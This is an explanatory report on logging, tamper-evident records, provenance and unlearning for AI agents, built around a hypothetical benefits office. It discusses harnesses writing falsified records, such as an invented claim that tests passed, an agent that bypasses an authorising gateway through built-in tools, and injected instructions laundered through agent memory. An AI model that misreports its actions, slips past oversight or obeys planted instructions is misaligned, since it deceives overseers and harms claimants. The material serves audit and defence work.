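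Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to technically allow for "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". They must be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market and the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

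Article 12 does not mention the person a decision affects. A system might therefore meet all of the article's stated purposes and still not record enough to explain why a particular claimant was refused.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Each party has to keep only the logs under its control. If a separate company hosts the model and holds part of the record, the office may need a contract that gives it access.

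Six months would be long enough for the claimant's complaint in June. But if her appeal reaches a tribunal in November, an office that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum will no longer have them. A period "appropriate" to deciding benefits should arguably include the time for appeals, though the Act does not say this explicitly. Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, so the tribunal might be able to read how the agent was supposed to work without finding out what it did.

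These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the benefits agent, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. A high-risk system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A city that installed its agent in 2026 and made no significant design changes could wait until then.

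### Standards still in draft

Two technical standards are meant to show engineers how to implement Article 12. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for AI logging, and prEN 18229-1, CEN's draft standard on trustworthiness, connects it to the Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reports that by 5 June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. Their catalogue entries give publication dates in mid-2027, about half a year before the first duties apply. If the EU then cites the European standard in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

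CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard, describes a log entry with a timestamp, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. Developers have to choose which events to log based on risk and justify the choice in their documentation. They also have to explain how accurate the timestamps are and what the system does when the log's memory is full.

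The same draft requires logging of error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, according to the summary in *EU AI Act* (2025) by VDE, a German technology association. All of these fields would be empty for the March refusal, because every tool call succeeded and the software carried out the agent's instructions.

The European draft defines traceability as being able to reconstruct enough from the logs for an authority or provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This definition again leaves out the claimant, although the international draft does mention redress for users as a possible aim of logging. The European draft is more helpful on retention, because it requires that if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For a tenant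 who loses her home, that could take much longer than six months.

Outside the EU, the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability and traceable identity as separate principles among its ten for managing the risks of AI agents. This separation fits the need to record both what an agent did and on whose authority. The paper also notes that developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects share responsibility for managing these risks. Each may hold a different part of the record.

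### What a log costs

Storage is probably the smallest cost of logging for a benefits office. If it handles 50,000 claims a year and each full record is 2 megabytes, mostly scanned documents, a year's log comes to 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap disk. Video or continuous sensor data would need far more space, and logging can slow a system down, according to the international draft. The office will probably spend more on staff to control access to the log, search it and answer claimants' requests.

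Logs also make it easy to watch staff. The field for human interventions can show how long each caseworker spent on a claim and how often she overrode the agent. If caseworkers expect managers to rank them on these figures, they may stop overriding the agent, and the office will lose corrections it needs. The office could give managers only team totals and release named entries only for a specific complaint or investigation.

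Claimants have even less control over what the log contains. It may show when they write to the office, how often they miss deadlines and what they said about their health, and a curious employee could browse all of it. A thief could take payslips, addresses and bank details, perhaps along with passwords that the agent passed to a tool as arguments. The harness should remove passwords before it writes an entry. Instead of copying a payslip, it can store a reference to the one in the case file, provided the office preserves the version the agent read.

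EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The office can justify keeping the March entries until the time for appeals has passed, but would struggle to justify keeping every payslip for ten years in case one proves useful. Removing names protects claimants but prevents the office from finding the people it owes money to. A reasonable compromise is to replace the names with codes and store the key separately under tighter access. Erasing a single entry is harder if the log uses a hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before it.

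### Full, sampled and risk-triggered logging

Full logging gives every claimant a record but intrudes most on privacy. Sampling intrudes less but helps the manager more than the claimant. Suppose the office keeps records for a random 5 per cent of decisions, and the arrears mistake affects forty renewals. The sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them, so a careful reader may discover the fault. But on average 38 of the forty families would have no record to support a correction.

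With risk-triggered logging, the system records details only when a stated condition occurs, such as an error or an unusual input. Someone has to choose those conditions in advance, but CEN concede in the international draft that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. The March refusal involved a genuine payslip and no error message, so an error trigger would have missed it. Logging every refusal would have caught it but would miss wrongful approvals, which can also hurt claimants when the office later demands the money back.

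The benefits office would do better to combine these methods. It could keep a small record of every decision, with the identifier, time, versions, tool calls, permission, human interventions and result. It could add the documents and the stated reasoning for every refusal or reduction, and for a random 5 per cent of the rest. If one claim in ten ends in a refusal or reduction, the office would keep full records for 14.5 per cent of its decisions. It could also keep full records of every decision for a short time and delete those nobody had questioned, but a thirty-day limit would have erased the claimant's documents in April, well before she complained.

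## How to tell whether a log is true and complete

In June the benefits office's outside auditor wants to know whether anyone has altered the records since March or left something out. A decades-old cryptographic method can detect alterations and takes almost no computing power, but it can't reveal omissions. To find those, the auditor needs another record to compare with the log.

### Hashes and hash chains

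A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit in a payslip gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a hash can identify a file.

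In a hash chain, each log entry's hash depends on all the entries before it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that authorises AI agents' actions from a separate machine and computes each entry's hash from its sequence number, its content and the previous entry's hash. Four entries from the March refusal might look like this, with invented four-character hashes.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
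|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens payslip | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent sets monthly wage to 2,310 | 7c1e | b52f |
| 3 | Agent sets payment to 0 | b52f | 09ad |
| 4 | Agent sends refusal letter | 09ad | e4d8 |

Suppose an employee of the software supplier wants to shift the blame and changes entry 2 to "Caseworker sets monthly wage to 2,310". When the auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2, she gets 31c6 instead of b52f, so she knows something has changed. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with 31c6, entry 2 passes the check, but entry 3 still lists b52f as the previous hash. To hide the edit, he has to recompute the hashes of entries 2, 3 and 4. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, and the chain then passes every internal check, but its final hash is no longer e4d8.

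The auditor can notice this only if she already knows that the chain ended in e4d8, so someone outside the employee's reach has to keep a copy of the latest hash. That copy also exposes an employee who deletes the last few entries, since the shortened chain would still pass every internal check. The office could also print the latest hash on its letters. The claimant's refusal letter would then carry 09ad, and she could show that the rewritten chain no longer contains it.

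The office can still rewrite anything it has logged since it last sent out a hash. If it sends its latest hash to the city auditor every midnight, it has almost 22 hours to rewrite a refusal from 02:10. Racioppi (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *Mandato*, a design for logging and limiting agents' actions, and suggests sending hashes more often or adding a second party's signature.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several places to keep the hashes. Storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit. Two organisations that agree in advance on whom to trust can use a timestamping service or a shared public log. Without such an agreement, the paper recommends a public blockchain, which cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. A city office and its auditor can easily agree on who should keep the hashes, so they would gain little from a blockchain.

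### Checking one entry in a million

To check an old entry in a hash chain, an auditor must recompute every link from that entry to a hash she trusts. A Merkle tree, another way of combining hashes, makes this much faster. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. An outside party holds the root, just as it would hold the latest hash of a chain.

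An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the log has eight entries and the claimant wants to check entry 3. The office gives her the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes her own entry, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. She doesn't need to see any other claimant's data.

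Each step doubles the number of entries covered, so three hashes are enough for eight entries and twenty are enough for a million. The proof's size therefore grows with the logarithm of the log's size. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) measured proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries. That is fourteen hashes of 32 bytes each, because log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, which rounds up to fourteen. Zhang also cites Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach, who showed in 2009 that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof.

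A consistency proof shows that today's log still contains an earlier version unchanged. For example, the auditor kept root A when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, so the office sends her B, the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. She hashes A and B together, and if the result matches today's root, the first four entries haven't changed. The size of these proofs also grows only logarithmically with the number of entries.

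Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees to protect billions of certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real website. It also has to deal with operators who show different versions of a public log to different people. The benefits office could show one log to the claimant and another to a tribunal, and each log would pass every check against its own root. The claimant and the tribunal would discover this only by comparing roots, so the office should publish each root where everyone can see it.

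### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

Because a hash chain exposes every deletion, the usual way to let the office erase a payslip is to keep the payslip out of the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues put only a short record in the chain, including a hash of the content, and store the encrypted content elsewhere. If each payslip has its own random key, the office can erase the payslip by destroying the key. Nobody can then read any encrypted copy, even in an old backup. The chain still verifies because none of its entries have changed.

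Destroying a key works only if nobody can recreate it. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate all their keys from one master secret, so they can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But anyone with the master secret could recalculate a key after the office destroyed it. Kodathala instead deletes the encrypted content and adds an entry to the chain to record the erasure. An office that uses this method also has to find and delete every backup.

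After the erasure, the office can still prove that it refused a claim at 02:10 on 14 March, but it can't prove what the payslip said. If the claimant complains, nobody can use the log to show that the agent mistook arrears for wages. She may be able to prove what the payslip said if she kept the original file, because its hash will match the one in the chain, but a photograph of a printed copy won't match.

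Hashes can also reveal information that the office meant to erase. If an entry contains the hash of a monthly wage, an employee can hash every amount up to €10,000, cent by cent, until one matches. A computer can make these million attempts in about a second. The office can prevent this by adding a long random value to the wage before hashing it, and destroying that value along with the key. The claimant would then need her own copy of the random value to prove what her wage was.

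Some personal data may remain in the chain itself, such as a case number and the time of the refusal. The office might also erase evidence of its own mistakes, so someone outside the team that made the decision should approve each erasure.

### Integrity is not completeness

A log has integrity if its entries have not changed since the software wrote them. It is complete if it contains every event that the software should have recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, notes that financial auditors already treat completeness separately from whether the recorded events happened. Zhao also points out that the fields in a log do not reveal events that were never recorded.

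Suppose an agent opens the payslip, retrieves last year's renewal and sets the payment to zero, but the harness doesn't log the retrieval. Another agent does the same without retrieving the renewal. The two logs can be identical, including their hashes and signatures. Any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both, so the auditor can't use it to determine which agent had the information to avoid the mistake. Sequence numbers don't reveal the omission, because the harness numbers only the entries it writes.

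The same argument applies to false entries. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes a system for recording and signing agents' actions, accepts that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. In tests, the system recorded every expected call to a model or an MCP tool but captured only about 65 per cent of the evidence that the test scenarios required, because it does not yet record some kinds of event. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not one of their goals.

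An office can make omissions less likely by sending all the agent's tool calls through a gateway that keeps its own log, but this works only if the agent has no way around the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent systems switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action and never used the gateway. The gateway's log would have been missing the action even if nobody had altered it.

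### What readers miss

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well outsiders can check the records of real agents. The title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct does not prove what it did.

They first had language models audit the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including several popular coding assistants. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep only a log that the software writes itself. One model had to quote the file and line behind every verdict, and another from a different company also found no framework with a checkable record. People didn't re-check this finding. They re-checked 33 of the audit's other findings and agreed with 26, just below the 80 per cent that the researchers had set as their standard. The audit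 left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record of a coding assistant called aider, then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a fabricated model statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it could detect only changes made after the records were written.

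A careful reader might be better than a hash chain at judging whether a log is true and complete. To test this, the researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks and made one change to each of 115 records by removing, rewriting or inventing an item. They refined their method until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably pick out the altered one. Three AI models then read the copies one at a time. Twenty people also read them, with three voting on each copy.

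| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it flagged more records overall, including honest ones. It flagged altered records at a rate 43 points higher than honest ones, about the same gap as Claude's 44. An auditor using Gemini would investigate many honest records, while one using Claude would miss half the altered ones.

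The models did better in other respects. They identified the underlying software fault in 74 to 91 per cent of runs when they had the records, compared with 17 per cent or less when they had only the final code. But they overstated the evidence for their answers. Among the passages they quoted as support, the share they described as resting on more than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the true share. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get a correct answer with much weaker support than the model reports.

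Omissions were particularly hard to spot. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply as doubtful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of the 14 faithful ones. Claude did better with the invented statement about the tests, which it flagged all 14 times. DeepSeek flagged 11 of those 14 records, the same number as among the faithful ones, so it could not tell them apart. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time. Anyone who uses a model to read logs should ask it explicitly whether the log can be trusted.

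### A second record

Every harness has to communicate with the model and act on its surroundings, so Dai and colleagues put a second recorder at these two points, outside the harness's control. The recorder kept a ledger of the messages between harness and model, the programs that started and the files that changed. A simple program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. If something appeared only in the ledger, the harness had left it out, and if it appeared only in the record, someone had invented or changed it.

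In the fairest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses with GPT-5.5. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also flagged every record when the researchers paired each one with the ledger of an unrelated run, so the rules were strict enough to detect mismatches.

The program caught 109 of 115 altered records from earlier runs, which the researchers had held out while developing their method. Its false alarms on these runs are harder to judge. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, it flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, mostly because the last tool output in a run never goes back to the model. After they added more exemptions, it flagged only one.

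The researchers later tested two more harnesses under the fixed rules, which brought the total to 140 unaltered records without a false alarm. The actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 2 per cent. In a benefits office with 50,000 claims a year, that would mean a thousand false alarms a year.

The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, had left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, or included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't allow, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model again, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Of 412 tool calls, 37 were missing, two of them for unknown reasons.

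A refused call changes nothing, so these records could still be right about what the agent did, but they would not show what it had tried to do. If a benefits agent tried to stop five payments at once and the harness refused, the manager would want to know. The researchers found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 came from one harness, SWE-agent.

Dai and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They gave a model the rules and asked it to slip one invented item into each of 100 records. The original program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After the first 50 attempts, they wrote a one-line fix. The fixed program caught all of the second 50 but raised a few more false alarms.

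In another experiment, the harness told the model that a failed software test had passed, so the false result also entered the ledger's copy of the messages between harness and model. But the ledger separately recorded that the test program had ended with an error. That record exposed all 11 false results and caused no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs. Similarly, a benefits office would need a record from the payment system, because the messages between harness and model would not show whether payments had stopped.

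These results come from programming tasks of at most seven minutes, all run by one team. The ledger can't check the instructions that a harness writes for the model, and for the last tool output it shows only whether the program succeeded. It also took up nearly three times as much storage as the records, although the researchers say it needs only slightly more than the records do.

The ledger depends on an honest operator too. If the benefits office runs it, the office can detect when its supplier's harness leaves things out, but a claimant who distrusts the office has no reason to trust the ledger. A copy that the office doesn't control would help her. In the 84 runs with GPT-5.5, the model provider's own copies matched the ledger for all 708 calls. But for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

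### The Post Office Horizon cases

British courts relied for years on records that one party controlled. The Post Office began using Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches in the 1990s. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office often accused the subpostmaster who ran the branch of theft, fraud or false accounting.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 convictions between 1999 and 2015, while Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports more than 900 prosecutions. By Mayer Brown's figures, convictions rose from about 8 a year in the eleven years before 1999 to more than 50 a year afterwards. A rise this large was a good reason to check the software, although better accounting could also have exposed more real thefts.

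According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, prosecutors in England and Wales once had to prove that a computer was operating properly before they could use its output as evidence. Parliament abolished this requirement in a 1999 Act that took effect in 2000. Since then, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

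In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to challenge the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that the prosecution then has to prove to the criminal standard that the computer was reliable. But the subpostmasters could not see inside Horizon to find that evidence, and the Post Office, which was prosecuting them, did not disclose bugs that it knew about.

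The subpostmasters brought a civil case, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting it, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. By 2021 courts were overturning convictions, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest, but some of those convicted had already been to prison.

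The repair is unfinished. The UK's benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters itself, and Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's reviews of those cases were running late.

The presumption still seems to be in force. In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change it, and it stopped taking responses that April. In September 2026 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still had the heading "Closed call for evidence", which suggests that the government had not published a response. The government that began the review has since left office.

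One possible reform would again require prosecutors to prove that their software works. The Ministry of Justice warned that this could slow trials and would not stop a party from misleading the court. It blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. But requiring the Post Office to prove that Horizon was reliable would have made it harder to convict people without examining the known bugs.

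If Horizon had used a hash chain and subpostmasters had kept the latest hash every night, they could have shown that someone later changed or deleted an entry in their accounts, but not that someone had added a new transaction in their name. The chain would also have preserved the false shortfalls that Horizon's bugs created, and it would still have passed verification. To challenge those shortfalls, subpostmasters needed records that Horizon had not written, such as till receipts or a bank's count of the branch's deposits.

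## Provenance: tracing a decision to its sources and its effects

Even an accurate and complete log only lists events in the order they happened. To find out how many other renewals went wrong in the same way, the manager also needs to know which events depended on which. A provenance record stores these dependencies.

### Entities, activities and agents

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published a general vocabulary for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a letter. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or running software, bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. The caseworker, the city and the AI agent are all agents in this vocabulary.

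| Relation | Meaning | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | An activity starts to use an entity | The assessment of a renewal uses the payslip |
| Generation | An activity produces an entity | The assessment produces a refusal |
| Derivation | One entity results from another | The refusal derives from the payslip |
| Attribution | An agent is responsible for an entity | The housing department is responsible for the rent table |
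| Association | An agent has a role in an activity | The AI agent carries out the assessment |
| Delegation | An agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility | The AI agent acts for the office |

Suppose the office pays rent up to a limit, which it looks up in a rent table by district and household size. The supplier produced version 4 of the model by fine-tuning an existing model, that is, training it further, on the office's past decisions. When a claim arrives, the harness sends the model a prompt with the office's instructions, and the agent retrieves the current rent table. The agent uses the model, the instructions, the table and the claimant's papers to reach a decision, which the payment system turns into a payment.

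Each version of the rent table needs its own identifier. In W3C's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can count as one entity before the trip and another after it. If the office overwrites January's table with a corrected one under the same name, its records will link old decisions to limits the agent never used.

Derivation requires more than usage. If an artist mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, W3C would not normally consider the painting to be derived from that paint. Similarly, if the agent opens the rent table but refuses a claim on income alone, the refusal would not normally count as derived from the table. W3C does not specify how to establish that one thing influenced another, so the record's designer has to choose a method.

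### Searching backward and forward

A backward search explains one decision. A reviewer starts from the March refusal and follows the links to the monthly wage of €2,310 and then to the total on the payslip. She can do this only if the record links each value to its source. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records these links for every argument of every tool call and treats a value as untrusted if its source is missing from the record.

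A forward search starts from a faulty source and finds everything that depended on it. Suppose the housing department discovers a wrong limit in January's rent table after the office has made 10,000 decisions. The office made 1,200 of them with model version 4, which the supplier had installed together with that table. In 180 cases, the agent used the wrong limit to calculate a payment. If reviewing a decision takes half an hour, the office needs 90 hours if it recorded which limit each calculation used, 600 hours if it recorded only the model version, and 5,000 hours if it recorded neither.

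| Provenance recorded | Decisions to reopen | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 5,000 hours |
| Model version | 1,200 | 600 hours |
| Source of each field | 180 | 90 hours |

One caseworker would need about three years to find the affected claimants without provenance, but just over two weeks with field-level provenance. Good provenance therefore reduces the work needed for reversal, which helps determine whether an exit is worth maintaining.

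The shorter list is safe only if no links are missing. The office can test this by reviewing a random sample of the 1,020 decisions that model version 4 made but the field-level search left out. If it checks 100 and finds no errors, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the search missed no more than 3 per cent of the 1,020, or roughly 30 decisions.

The search takes almost no time. In a test by Seyedkazemi Ardebili on a graph with 10 million links, 99 per cent of forward searches five steps deep finished within 45.5 milliseconds. Most of the effort goes into getting every system to record its links.

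The links should also continue past the payment. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for a chain that runs from source data through the decision and its effects to the resulting new data. If the supplier trains its next model on this year's decisions, a forward search should also find the 180 wrong payments in that model's training data.

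### What a signature on a model proves

The office can keep provenance for its own decisions, but other companies made the model and the harness. Those companies can provide attestations, which are signed statements about files. A common format, in-toto, combines a file's hash with claims about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies claims about how the file was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), these include the builder, the build instructions and the hashes of other software that went into it. Sigstore, a signing system, gives developers short-lived keys tied to their online identities and records the signatures in a public log, so they don't have to protect one secret key for years.

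*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a specification that applies the same approach to all the files in a model's directory. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signatures at download is still a manual step, and they give no protection if it is skipped.

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed exactly these bytes, but not that the model is accurate or that the signer's claims about its training are true. The office also needs to know whose signature to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) lists three ways SLSA lets users form this expectation: trust whatever they see the first time, ask the producer, or read it in the source code. An office with a supply contract could name the expected signer there.

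The signed file may not be the one that runs. Many people who run models on their own machines use quantized copies, which store the model's weights with less precision to save memory and are often made by third parties. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of these copies on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough for an outsider to recreate the files, partly because the file format has no field for the build environment. A dishonest third party could alter a copy and still give it a valid signature.

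But the copies can be recreated. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that disclosed most of their inputs. They failed with the published information alone. When they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the missing compression recipe, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. Suppliers could publish these details with little effort. Even an exact match would only show that the copy came from the original, so it would not reveal a fault in the original.

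Attestations are still rare for ordinary software. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found them for 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of packages in four large public registries. They then tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from source. The rebuilds matched the published versions more often for packages with attestations, but mostly because projects that adopt attestations also have better build practices. When they rebuilt the same packages with and without the attested information, using it raised the share they could verify by at most 3.6 percentage points, and slightly lowered the share in one registry.

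Some attestations also pointed to the wrong source code. An automated release process may edit the code before building the package, while the attestation records the version that triggered the process. An attestation with a valid signature can therefore still mislead people who rely on it.

An AI bill of materials is meant to be a machine-readable list of a model's datasets, licences and components. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated 97,940 of these from public information on Hugging Face, covering models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Every bill had the basic fields that identify a model, but only 39 per cent named any datasets, and only 211 bills contained a meaningful description. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.9 million models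 and found that 7.1 per cent declared their training datasets and 29.6 per cent declared the model they were based on. An office that picks a typical public model will usually be unable to trace it to its data.

Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed history to an image or document. If a payroll company added them to its payslips, the office could tell that a payslip was genuine, although the wage on it might still be wrong. Resaving a file or taking a screenshot can remove the credentials, so their absence isn't evidence of forgery.

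### Instructions that lose their label

Provenance also matters while an AI agent is working, because documents can contain instructions. Suppose a forged letter from a landlord includes the sentence "The office has approved payment to this new account." One agent summarizes the letter for another as "Payment to new account approved." The second agent can't tell that the approval came from the letter and not from a caseworker.

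*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this safety attribute laundering. The content may survive intact, but later parts of the system can no longer tell an outsider's claim from an authorised policy. Checking the summary's wording can't recover the source, just as it couldn't recover the arrears missing from a summarised payslip.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) tested several partial defences for agents that store summaries in memory. Filtering by source after an ordinary summary failed because summarising had already removed the source's level of authority. Keeping the source in the summary's text was not enough, since the agent could still act on an instruction from that source. A check before each action blocked attacks, but without reliable provenance it also blocked actions that the user had confirmed. The full defence stores authority separately from the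 text and checks it before the agent acts.

Information has to keep its source label through every step. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), attackers sent false information through a tool that the agent trusted. The attacks always succeeded when the information took on the tool's level of trust and never succeeded when it kept the lower level of its original source. The paper leaves the difficult part, carrying the label through every trusted tool, for future work.

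Information from a low-trust source may still be true. The claimant's explanation that her payslip includes arrears would carry the same low-trust label as a forged letter from a stranger. The office should therefore use labels to limit what information can do, without discarding it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that a web page may be safe to summarise but unsafe if its text determines who receives an email. Likewise, a claimant's message could prompt a recheck of her wage but never change a bank account without a caseworker's approval.

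Labels work best when the agent copies a value, such as an account number. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a document can also influence which action an agent chooses, even if none of its words appear in the result. Traditional tracking software follows values through a program's memory, but a language model combines everything in its prompt, so nobody can simply follow the document's effect from one step to the next.

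### Influence inside a trained model

The same problem is worse for training data. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 past decisions used to fine-tune model version 4 relied on a faulty rent table from an earlier year. Provenance records can show that the model derives from all 100,000 and that 1,200 new decisions derive from the model, but not which of the 1,200 would have been different without the faulty 2,000. The office would again have to reopen all 1,200 cases.

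The supplier could delete the faulty decisions from its files, but the model would still contain whatever it learned from them. The direct remedy is to train the model again without them. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the cost of a single training run for a large model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars. Machine unlearning is meant to produce a similar result for less money by adjusting the existing model.

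*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that unlearning means removing the influence of a specified set of data, and that the result should be compared with a model retrained without that set. A retrained model may still answer questions about the deleted data if the answers can be inferred from the remaining data.

*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (Ye, 2026) measured how leaving a period out of the training data changes small models that forecast share-price volatility. Each model took only minutes to train, so Ye could compare 3,200 pairs trained with and without a particular period. One model that had never seen data from 2020 still predicted that year's ranking of shares with a correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for a model that had. Trying to delete 2020 by making a model bad at predicting that year would therefore have moved it further from the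 correct result, which is a model trained without the 2020 data.

A deletion request also needs a clear scope. Ye distinguishes four levels, each of which includes the ones before it. For the rent table, the supplier could start by removing past decisions whose outcomes depended on the faulty limits. At the second level, it would also remove any training example that showed the table, and at the third, figures calculated from the table, such as average rents. At the fourth and strictest level, it would also revisit its own choices, for example if it had selected model version 4 because that version agreed best with the faulty decisions.

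Ye tested unlearning on 12 combinations of model and method, and only one stayed close to the retrained model in all four test periods. Methods that worked for one model or period often failed for another, so a supplier can't safely assume that a method that worked elsewhere will work on its own model.

### How to check that a model has forgotten

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) argues that people who ask a company to delete their data are entitled to evidence that their data no longer affects the model. A common test checks whether the deleted records can be told apart from records the model never saw. People often take a score of 0.5, which is no better than guessing, as proof that the model has forgotten the deleted records.

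Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models they had retrained without the deleted records. It should have given about 0.5 every time, but for one combination of model and data it gave 0.257, so it would have rejected a perfect deletion. The "unseen" records came from a different population from the deleted ones. When Gulati and Wunder replaced the unseen records with ones comparable to the deleted records, the score rose to 0.523.

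They then tested three unlearning methods on a combination where the test did work. To pass, a method had to score close to 0.5, move the model at least halfway towards the retrained one on the deleted records, and leave its performance on other text almost unchanged. No method passed in any configuration they tried. Some badly damaged models would have passed on the forgetting score alone, because a model that is worse at everything also stops recognising the deleted records. The experiments show that a supplier's good score means little unless the supplier has run the same test on a retrained model. They used small language models and deleted only fine-tuning data, so they do not show that unlearning must fail.

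A test can also miss real influence, so an audit that finds none may just be too weak. Ye found that when a model had memorised little from a period, versions trained with and without that period's data could behave so similarly that an audit could hardly tell them apart. Even when unlearning seems to work, the information may be recoverable. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that attacks extracted deleted data more often when more knowledge of it remained inside the model.

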